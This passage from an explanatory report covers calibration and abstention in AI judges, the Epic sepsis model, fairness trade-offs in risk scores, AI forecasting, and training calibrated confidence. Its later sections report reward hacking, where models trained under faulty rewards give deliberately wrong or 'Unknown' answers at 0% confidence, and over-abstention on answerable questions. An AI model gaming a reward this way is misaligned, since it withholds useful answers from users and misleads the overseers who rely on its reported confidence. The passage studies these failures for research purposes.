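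Jung and colleagues ran the method 1,000 times on each of two data sets, with different random splits between calibration and test cases. The judges were Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. "Target met" is the share of runs in which agreement with people reached the target.

| Data and target | Method | Comparisons decided | Target met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 90% | GPT-4 Turbo decides everything | 100% | 0% |
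| Summaries, 90% | GPT-4 Turbo decides if its confidence is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Summaries, 90% | Trust or Escalate | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot replies, 85% | GPT-4 Turbo decides everything | 100% | 0% |
| Chatbot replies, 85% | GPT-4 Turbo decides if its confidence is at least 85% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Chatbot replies, 85% | Trust or Escalate | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The second and fifth rows show the results of taking a judge's confidence at face value. On the chatbot replies, this rule hardly ever reached its target because the judge was confident about almost everything. Trust or Escalate met both targets about as often as promised, but left between a third and a half of the comparisons undecided.

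The savings depend on the settings. With one simulated rater and an 80% target on the chatbot replies, the method decided 77.6% of comparisons and cost 21.5% as much as having GPT-4 judge everything once. With five simulated raters and the 85% target in the table, it cost 2.8 times as much as that single pass.

"Agreement with people" also means different things in the two data sets. The summaries have several human votes each, so the guarantee is about agreement with the majority. For the chatbot replies, which have one vote each, it is about agreement with a single person. If people would split 60/40 on a comparison, no judge can expect to agree with that person more than 60% of the time.

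The comparisons on which the method abstained were harder for people as well. Jung and colleagues collected three to five new votes on each chatbot comparison. On average, 81.5% of raters sided with the majority when the method abstained, compared with 90.2% when it decided. Both figures probably overstate agreement, because small panels make opinion look more united than it is. If opinion is actually split 60/40, for example, the larger side of a three-person panel averages 76% of the votes.

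This supports the earlier warning that a reviewer's error rate over all cases can understate their error rate on the cases a system defers. If the aim is to match the majority, one extra person will often fail on the disputed comparisons. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) distinguishes between tasks with a correct answer, where calibrated confidence flags likely errors, and questions of preference, where it preserves legitimate differences of opinion. A more expert reviewer can help when there is a correct answer, but for questions of preference it makes more sense to ask several people and record the split.

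### Using a judge on a different kind of work

Trust or Escalate kept its promised success rate when the calibration and test cases came from different chatbots. Moving to a different kind of task is a harder test. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) asked thirteen judges how likely answers were to be correct in eight areas, including mathematics, summaries and computer code. Most of the judges were small open models, but one was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers recalibrated each judge in one area and applied the correction in another. Platt scaling corrections had a harm rate of 34% in the new area. Temperature scaling fitted to 16 labelled answers from the new area had a harm rate of 9%.

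Comparing accuracy in the old and new areas doesn't show whether a correction will carry over. Suppose a judge gives half the answers a 75% chance of being correct and the other half 25%, and both figures are right. In a new area, the two rates could be reversed. Overall accuracy would still be 50%, but every probability would be wrong by 50 points. Afrin and Shihab found only a weak link between accuracy gaps and failed corrections, and it nearly disappeared when the answers came from a second model. Their formal test for failed corrections detected only 13% of them, even with 1,024 labelled answers. A few labelled answers from the new area are therefore better used to recalibrate than to check the old correction.

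## Risk scores and forecasts compared with what happened

A risk score gives the probability of an event, such as an infection, a missed loan payment or a new arrest. Anyone who has kept enough scores, and records of whether each event happened, can compare the two. AUROC is the chance that a person who had the event got a higher score than a person who did not.

### What outcomes cannot show

Checking a risk score against outcomes requires groups of people, because one patient with a stated risk of 30% may fall ill or stay well whether the true risk is 10% or 60%. The result depends on the choice of groups.

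Checking a risk score takes far more cases when the event is rare. If a system gives each person in a group a 50% risk, about 100 people are enough to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is within a fifth of that figure, between 40% and 60%. For a stated risk of 1%, the same relative precision (between 0.8% and 1.2%) takes about 9,500 people.

Acting on a warning also changes the outcome. If 100 patients each have a 40% risk of falling ill and treatment prevents half the cases, only 20 fall ill, and the score looks twice as high as it should be. If the hospital then lowered the score to 20% and stopped treating patients at that level, 40 of the next 100 would fall ill. Hospitals can avoid this problem by first recording a system's scores without showing them to anyone.

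### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had tested it thoroughly.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's risk scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63, and its calibration was also poor.

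With an alert at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. About one in eight of these (843) involved sepsis. The other 1,709 sepsis cases had no alert, so the model caught 33% of cases, compared with the 18% expected from flagging the same number of stays at random. In most of the cases it caught, doctors had already given antibiotics promptly. The remaining 183 patients had not received them promptly, so staff would have had to look at 38 flagged patients to find each one the alert might have helped.

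Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it reduces false alarms. It does, but it cannot catch more cases than the lower threshold, which caught 33% of them. With an AUROC of 0.63, the model either misses many cases or raises many false alarms at every threshold.

Epic's own tests had produced AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83. Part of the gap comes from the definition of the outcome. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which give little information about when sepsis began.

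Timing matters because some of the model's inputs reflect what doctors already suspect. The first version, for example, used antibiotic orders as a predictor. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later test on 77,000 patients, in which the model usually identified sepsis only after doctors had begun to act. The AUROC was 0.87 with scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 with scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 with scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

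### Scores that change meaning between hospitals

Results elsewhere were similar to Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the sepsis model's first version and found an average AUROC of 0.65. In one of those studies, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

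Even a model that ranks patients equally well everywhere can lose its calibration when the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, changes. Suppose 70 of every 1,000 patients at one hospital develop sepsis. A model gives the same score to 10 of those 70 and to 40 of the other 930, so 10 of the 50 patients with that score, or 20%, develop sepsis. At a second hospital, only 20 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis, but the patients with sepsis and those without it each resemble their counterparts at the first. About 3 patients with sepsis and 42 without it get that score, so it corresponds to a risk of about 6%.

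If only the base rate of sepsis differs from the training data, a hospital that knows its own rate can correct the model's scores. If its sepsis patients also look different from those in the training data, the model ranks patients less accurately too, and recalibrating the scores won't fix the ranking.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adapt using their own past cases. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, all of which had adapted it. The table shows the results when each health system sets the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

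| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False alarms among patients without sepsis | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Flagged patients who have sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at every site. It also kept most of its AUROC (0.80 to 0.90) when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But no single threshold would suit all four systems. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. MetroHealth had the best AUROC and the fewest false alarms per patient without sepsis, but a flag there was less likely to be right than one in Oregon because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

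These figures leave out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model cannot score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases.

The alerts may also have influenced the outcomes. Under the study's definition, a patient counts as having sepsis only if a doctor orders a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can make the patient more likely to count as a sepsis case and the alert more likely to be correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small. However, the older version had already been sending alerts at all four sites, so this comparison can't show what would have happened without alerts.

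Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by running the second version silently at the nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham health system. They compared the same scores with three standard definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, 1.2% to 2.9% of visits involved sepsis and the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. The scores run from 0 to 100, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. Read as probabilities, they had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.05 to 0.07, which is smaller than the figures for language models in earlier sections but larger than the base rate of sepsis. Giving every patient a risk of 2.9% would have produced an ECE of 0 under the definition that counted the most cases, but it would have been useless for choosing whom to examine.

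A model's measured accuracy can depend as much on how researchers count the alerts as on the hospital. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed 31,951 stays in two ways. The usual method counts each patient once, using the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUROC of 0.86 and 6 false alerts for each true one. The other method compares each hour's score with whether sepsis followed within eight hours, which is closer to what a doctor needs to know when an alert appears. It gave an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for each true one.

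Tuttle and colleagues tested the version not adapted to local patients, so an adapted model would probably get a higher hourly figure than theirs. At the four systems in the table, individual scores predicted sepsis within 12 hours with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.85.

### Why calibration does not settle fairness

Base rates also differ between groups scored by the same system. In the example below, each group has 100 people, everyone gets a score of 0.8 or 0.1, and both scores exactly match the outcome rates in both groups. The system flags everyone who scores 0.8.

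| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 0.8 | 50 people, 40 events | 10 people, 8 events |
| Scored 0.1 | 50 people, 5 events | 90 people, 9 events |
| Base rate | 45% | 17% |
| People without the event who are flagged | 10 of 55 (18%) | 2 of 83 (2%) |
| Events missed | 5 of 45 (11%) | 9 of 17 (53%) |

A score of 0.8 means the same chance of the event in both groups, but the error rates differ. Among people who will not have the event, those in group A are about eight times as likely as those in group B to be flagged. Among people who will have it, those in group B are almost five times as likely as those in group A to be missed.

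Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that conflicts of this kind are unavoidable. Let p be a group's base rate, y the average score of people who have the event, and x the average score of people who don't. If the scores are calibrated, their average over the whole group equals the base rate:

py + (1 − p)x = p,

which rearranges to

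y = 1 − x(1 − p)/p.

A risk score is calibrated within a group if, for example, 70% of the people in that group who score 0.7 have the predicted outcome. In group A, the average score is 0.23 for people without the outcome and 0.72 for people with it. In group B, the averages are 0.12 and 0.43. If two groups have different base rates, calibrated scores can give them the same two averages only by predicting every case perfectly, which makes the averages 0 and 1. Without perfect prediction or equal base rates, a score can't have all three of these properties: calibration within each group, equal averages for people without the outcome, and equal averages for people with it.

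Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a similar result for yes/no flags. If v is the share of flags that are right and m the share of events missed, the share of people without the event who are flagged is

p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

With the same v and m in both groups, the group with the higher base rate must have more false flags.

These results came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. The company that made COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for black and white defendants. Both claims could be true, because recorded reoffending was more common among the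 black defendants.

People who put calibration first argue that a decision-maker should treat people with equal risk the same way. Corbett-Davies and colleagues, in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2023), point out that error rates depend on how risk is spread within a group, so they differ between groups even when everyone faces the same threshold. Forcing error rates to match can also do harm. To miss only 11% of events in group B, the system would have to flag about 71 of the 90 people who scored 0.1, and would then wrongly flag about 80% of those in B who will not have the event.

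People who put error rates first focus on those affected by the mistakes. A defendant who would not have reoffended is not helped by knowing that the score was right on average for others who received it. The records may also be biased. If police make more arrests in one neighbourhood for the same behaviour, a score calibrated to arrests will reproduce that difference. Calibration is also easy to achieve with little information. A system that gave everyone in group B a score of 0.17 would be perfectly calibrated, yet flag nobody and miss every event. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also accept this last objection, and warn that someone could deliberately leave out useful information to disadvantage a group.

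Which error matters more depends on what a flag does. If it brings extra medical care, group B has the stronger complaint, because the system misses more than half of the events in that group. If it leads to detention, group A has the stronger complaint. Changing the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. Better information about each person helps with both, because the differences between the groups' error rates shrink as scores move closer to 0 and 1.

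### Abstention can widen the gaps

A system that serves a group badly may be confident in its mistakes about that group, so passing doubtful cases to a person may not protect the group. In the following example, the system answers only its high-confidence cases.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right if it answers everything | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 75% |
| High-confidence cases | 59 of 60 right | 20 of 40 right | 79% |

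Abstaining raises accuracy from 90% to 98% in group A but lowers it from 60% to 50% in group B. Overall accuracy rises, so the total alone does not show the decline in group B.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) reports this pattern in trained classifiers. On five image and text datasets, abstaining on low-confidence cases raised average accuracy but often widened the accuracy gaps between groups, and in some cases it lowered a group's accuracy. This tends to happen when a classifier relies on a shortcut that works for most people but fails for a minority, such as using a person's sex to guess their hair colour. When the researchers used a training method that made accuracy similar across groups before any abstention, abstaining helped every group.

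If confidence is calibrated within each group, abstaining on low-confidence cases can't lower any group's accuracy, but one group may gain more than another. A deferral system's error rate and answer rate therefore need to be checked separately for each group.

### Language models as sources of risk scores

People can ask a language model how likely a job applicant is to succeed or a borrower is to repay. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner tested such estimates on US census data in *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024). They gave 17 models ten facts about a person, such as age and occupation, and asked whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. People with the same ten facts can have different incomes, so even a perfect forecaster would often have to give a middling probability.

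The researchers obtained the probability either by having the model choose between two options and reading off its output probabilities, or by asking it for a number.

| Model | ECE, two options | ECE, number | AUROC, two options | AUROC, number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-trained | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
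| Mixtral 8x22B, instruction-trained | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o mini, instruction-trained | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

When questions offered two answer options, training a model to follow instructions generally made its calibration worse. Base models were too cautious, giving nearly everyone a score around 0.5. Instruction-trained versions often gave scores near 0 or 1, even when Cruz and colleagues supplied only a person's race and place of birth, which are weak predictors of income. Asking for a number instead improved calibration for most instruction-trained models but slightly reduced the AUROC.

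Poor calibration made the models classify people less accurately than their ability to rank them would allow. The instruction-trained Llama 3 70B ranked people better than a simple statistical formula fitted to 1.5 million census records, which had an AUROC of 0.79. But the formula was well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.03, and classified 74% of people correctly with a cut-off of 50%. Llama classified only 69% correctly when it chose between two options.

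Some models were also miscalibrated by race. In the worst case, the instruction-trained Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people scores 0.17 lower on average than Asian people with the same actual chance of a high income. Unlike the gap between groups A and B, this one is not an unavoidable result of different base rates, and recalibrating each group separately could reduce it. Most of the other models had smaller gaps, and some base models erred in the opposite direction.

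All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are of little use for judging current ones. But they show that the wording of a question can greatly change a model's calibration while hardly affecting how it ranks cases, so a calibration test in one format is weak evidence of calibration in another.

### Language models as forecasters of events

In forecasting tournaments, participants estimate the probabilities of public events, such as an election result or a new law. People with exceptional records in past tournaments are called superforecasters. *ForecastBench* (2024) is the main forecasting benchmark for language models. It initially tested 17 models and uses the Brier score to score them. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists some of *ForecastBench*'s early results.

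| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.096 |
| General public | 0.121 |
| Best model, shown the crowd's forecast | 0.122 |
| Best model on its own | 0.136 |
| 50% for every question | 0.25 |

Superforecasters have since lost their lead on this benchmark. In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that a specialised AI system's performance was statistically indistinguishable from theirs. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform with its own benchmark, still put its professional forecasters ahead of AI in February 2026 and projected that AI might overtake them by mid-2027. In July 2026, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI systems had reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench.

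On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Winning takes some luck, so the number of AI systems near the top is better evidence of AI forecasting skill than the win. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such tournaments to exhibition matches and calls them less stringent than a head-to-head test. A forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen wrote it before the Cup ended.

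Two forecasters can be statistically indistinguishable and still differ in accuracy. If the difference between their penalties typically varies by 0.2 from question to question, chance alone could shift the average difference over 500 unrelated questions by about 0.018 in either direction. A test of that size would probably detect the early gap of 0.025 between superforecasters and the public, but it could easily miss a gap of 0.01.

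A Brier score also shows little about calibration in particular ranges of probability, especially the lowest. If a forecaster gives 1% to events that happen 3% of the time, the error adds only 0.0004 to the average penalty on those questions, but being wrong by a factor of three could matter a lot to someone preparing for disasters. Checking for such errors requires counting outcomes separately in each range, and at that rate 100 forecasts of 1% would include only about three events. A forecaster can therefore match another's overall score and still be poorly calibrated on rare events.

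### Keeping the answers out of the test

If a language model's training data includes the outcome of an event, its "forecast" of that event is only recall. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that fixed sets of past questions became unreliable for this reason. Newer benchmarks, including ForecastBench and Metaculus's benchmark, use questions about events that haven't happened yet and score the answers later. This rules out leakage of outcomes, but forecasts about 2030 can't be scored until then.

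Developers who want faster results test their systems on past events, using snapshots of the information available at the time. The model's training data must end before the event, and its searches must not return later articles or pages updated since then. A developer who repeatedly adjusts a system and tests it on the same past questions will end up with settings that suit those questions, so the final test must use new questions.

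An AI system that is good at forecasting what will happen may not be as good at forecasting what would happen if someone took a certain action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts interviewed expected gradual improvement but thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters. Conditional forecasts are also harder to check. If a government is deciding whether to adopt a policy, only the forecast for the option it chooses can later be compared with an outcome.

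## Attempts to train calibrated confidence and abstention

Most of the models tested so far were not specifically trained to state their confidence accurately. Developers can train for this directly by teaching a model to predict whether it will succeed, or by rewarding it for reporting its confidence honestly and abstaining when it should.

### Confidence before and after post-training

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would get it right. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) reports that adding a probe, a small predictor that reads the model's internal state, worked better than training the model to write out its prediction as a number. In 2023, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 showed that the model was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after post-training,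 the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. Together, the two results suggested that models hold usable information about their chances of being right and that later training can degrade it.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in base models, the confidence expressed in words generally agrees better with output probabilities as the models get larger. This agreement is weaker in instruction-trained models, and the larger ones often have output probabilities close to 1.

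Post-training methods affect confidence differently. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained copies of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in three ways on the same mathematics problems. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated correct solutions from a larger model. In distillation, it wrote its own solutions while the larger model supplied a target probability for each piece of text. In reinforcement learning, it earned a reward whenever its final answer was right. The researchers then measured how concentrated each model's output probabilities were before, during and after its reasoning.

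| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, majority vote | Accuracy, vote among the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |

The distilled model's confidence before reasoning was the best predictor of which problems it would solve. The reinforcement-trained model's AUROC of 0.32 is worse than chance, but reversing its confidence ranking would give 0.68, higher than any other model in the table, if the reversal also held on new problems.

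During reasoning, the fine-tuned model's confidence was the most useful. Stopping its least confident solutions early raised accuracy on one competition from 18.8% to 26.9%, while using 30% of the text. After reasoning, only the reinforcement-trained model gained much from voting with just its most confident solutions. In the distilled model, wrong solutions ended up with higher confidence than right ones, so the same filter kept the wrong solutions.

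These results come from one small model and one subject. They also concern output probabilities, so stated confidence may behave differently. They are still a reason to doubt that post-training simply makes confidence worse, because each method left useful confidence at a different point in the reasoning.

### A reward for right answers and honest confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so training doesn't correct a model that overstates it. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) subtract the squared error of the stated confidence from the usual reward. If the model states confidence q, the reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one.

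Suppose the answer has probability p of being right. The expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

As with the Brier score, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting the true probability p that its answer is right, and the expected reward is then p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36 if the model reports 60%, and 0.27 if it reports 90%. An answer with a 30% chance has an expected reward of at most 0.09.

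The reward for being right is essential, because with the squared error alone, an honest 60% answer loses 0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence loses nothing. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this exploit confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They prove that a reward that makes honest confidence reports optimal prevents the exploit if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at the lowest confidence the model can state. Damani and colleagues' reward meets this condition, because both earn 0 at 0% confidence. If the squared error counted double, a right answer at 0% confidence would earn −1 and a wrong one 0. A deliberately wrong answer would then earn more than an honest attempt whenever the true chance of being right was below 50%.

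Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model under different rewards. The table shows its accuracy on reading questions after they randomly removed two source passages from each, which left some questions without necessary evidence.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
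| Right answers minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Right answers minus logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Minus squared error, no payment for right answers | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the penalty reduced the number of right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as one would expect if the model declined to answer questions it was unlikely to get right. Some of the models that Tan and colleagues trained with faulty rewards ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

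The doubled penalty hardly changed accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to almost zero on another. A reward that passes the test can also lower accuracy. One such reward, which has the same formula as the Behavioral Alignment Score from the section on deferral, produced 33% accuracy on the easy problems of the second set, compared with 53% for rewarding right answers alone.

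A model that exploits a faulty reward can look perfectly calibrated. In a toy prediction task, Damani and colleagues replaced the squared error with the logarithmic penalty, and the model learned to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time. Its ECE, Brier score and accuracy were all 0.00. With the squared error, accuracy was 34.4% and the ECE was 0.02. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the squared error's upper limit of 1. But a limit alone is not enough, because the doubled squared error also has one and still caused harm. The penalty must also be small enough relative to the reward for a right answer.

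Damani and colleagues' reward works as intended on the kinds of question used in training. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, it kept accuracy close to that of ordinary training in most cases. On one set of mathematics problems, it also produced a well-calibrated model, while the model trained only for right answers was the most overconfident of those compared.

Better calibration can come with worse discrimination, however. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked three calibration methods, including Damani and colleagues', through training and found that the Brier score and ECE improved while the AUROC fell. A model that gets half its answers right and always reports 95% confidence has a Brier score of 0.45. If it learns to report 50% every time, the score drops to 0.25, even though its confidence still doesn't distinguish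 right answers from wrong ones.

A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward confidence figures that the model produces. If a model nearly always writes 90 or 95, training rarely reinforces a figure like 40, even on hard questions where it would score higher. Adding a supervised stage before reinforcement learning doubled the number of different figures the models produced per question, and improved the Brier score, ECE and AUROC without lowering accuracy.

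### What trained confidence follows on unfamiliar questions

Yax and colleagues tested whether models trained to predict their own accuracy learn to recognise their errors in general or only learn which topics they do badly on. They used ten open-weight models and multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. They trained each model, with an added probe, to predict the probability it would give to the correct option, then tested it on categories left out of that training.

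The untrained models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with this probability (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73. Part of the gain may come from the change of format, since Yax and colleagues compared figures written by the untrained models with readings from the probe after training.

They then checked whether the trained confidence followed accuracy or consistency. Consistency measures how strongly the model favours one option, right or wrong. A model that gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three has a consistency of 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, but an accuracy of 0.01. For one model, Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters, the correlations were as follows:

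| Training and test subject | With accuracy | With consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The arithmetic test resembled the training questions because its difficulty lay between levels the model had practised, whereas the medical test covered new specialities. When Yax and colleagues gave arithmetic-trained models questions on science or medicine, the models' confidence switched to following consistency. Across all the test questions, confidence moved further from accuracy and closer to consistency as the questions became less like the training ones.

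Yax and colleagues conclude that early in training, a model learns to detect how settled its own answer is, which works on any subject. Later, it learns how well it has done on particular kinds of question, which helps only with similar ones.

Consistency is often a reasonable guide, because a competent model's most frequent answer is usually right. It fails when the model has firmly learned something false. On the medical questions, Qwen3.5's trained confidence never fell below 25%, the level of a random guess, even where the model almost always chose the same wrong option, and many of those errors received high confidence. Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may be undetectable from inside the model, since a falsehood learned from its training text can produce the same internal signal as a truth.

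Repeating a question doesn't always expose a model's errors. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 100 trivia questions and compared each answer with three more from the same model. One model made nine errors, and in four of them all three extra answers agreed with the original. The same happened in two of the other model's eight errors. These counts are very small, but they fit the earlier warning that semantic entropy misses errors which the model repeats. Stated confidence predicted correctness much better than agreement did, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 compared with 0.765 and 0.790. Stated confidence may therefore contain information that a few repeated answers don't provide, at least on popular trivia.

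Detecting consistent errors requires evidence from outside the model, such as a reference source or a set of checked answers on the same subject. A hospital that wants reliable confidence estimates on eye diseases should therefore include questions about them in the training or recalibration set. Good results in other branches of medicine would not show that the model can recognise its consistent errors about eyes.

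### Paying a model to abstain

A developer can train a model to choose between answering and saying "I don't know", instead of training it to state a probability. A common scheme gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a value r between the two for abstaining. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of 2p − 1, so answering is better than abstaining when p is above (1 + r)/2. This threshold is 50% if r is 0 and 75% if r is 0.5.

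If the reward for abstaining, r, is too high, the model refuses questions it could usefully answer. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores -1, and r is 0.5. If the model has a 70% chance of being right on each of 40 questions, answering scores 0.4 per question on average. The model therefore does better by declining all 40, which gives up 28 right answers to avoid 12 wrong ones. If users gain nothing from an abstention, they would have preferred the answers. When r is 1 or more, answering can never score higher than abstaining, however sure the model is.

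Even the right reward may not produce the intended behaviour. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a reinforcement-learning method called TruthRL to retrain three models with different rewards. The table shows the share of questions answered in three of the nine combinations of model and question set.

| Payment for abstaining | Answering pays above | Qwen2.5, TriviaQA | Qwen3, PopQA | Llama 3.1, PopQA |
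|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 73.9% | 20.3% | 38.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 72.7% | 20.1% | 43.4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 72.7% | 19.0% | 45.5% |

In eight of the nine combinations, the answer rate varied by less than 5 percentage points. The exception was Llama on PopQA, which answered more questions as the reward for abstaining rose. Nearly constant answer rates would be right only if hardly any question had between a 25% and 75% chance of being answered correctly.

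This training method samples several replies to each question and compares their rewards, which helps explain the weak response. If every reply abstains, the rewards are equal and nothing pushes the model back towards answering, so a model that drifts into refusing a question can get stuck. If every reply is an answer, the reward for a right one is 2 higher than for a wrong one, regardless of the reward for abstaining. The reward for abstaining therefore affects training only when the replies to a question include both answers and abstentions.

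Terven and colleagues used a similar method and tested it on trivia. When the training reward followed the threshold stated in the prompt, raising that threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered the answer rate by 2.0 percentage points. In a control where the reward ignored the threshold, the same change lowered the answer rate by 2.2 points. Tying the reward to the threshold therefore did not detectably increase the threshold's effect on how often the model answered.

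Zhang and colleagues also asked what abstention training improves. A system that answers a fixed share of questions can reduce its errors by answering more accurately or by choosing better which questions to decline. TruthRL chose which questions to decline about as well as a semantic-entropy filter on the original model. Of the questions TruthRL declined, the original model would have got 84.3% wrong, compared with 84.6% of those the filter declined. TruthRL's advantage came from giving more correct answers.

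They therefore trained models only for accuracy and used a separate filter to decide which answers to release. The table shows the share of wrong answers, averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions. Within each row, every method answers the same share of questions.

| Abstention method | Its own errors | Original model with a probe | Accuracy-trained model with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
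| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, payment 0 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The separate approach clearly beat R-Tuning and UCPO. It beat TruthRL only by a small margin, which came from Qwen3, the one reasoning model. TruthRL did very slightly better on average on the other two models. In practice, a filter gives more control, because changing its threshold lets one model serve users with different tolerance for errors. TruthRL had to be retrained for each reward setting, and even then its behaviour hardly changed.

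### Agents that learn to predict failure

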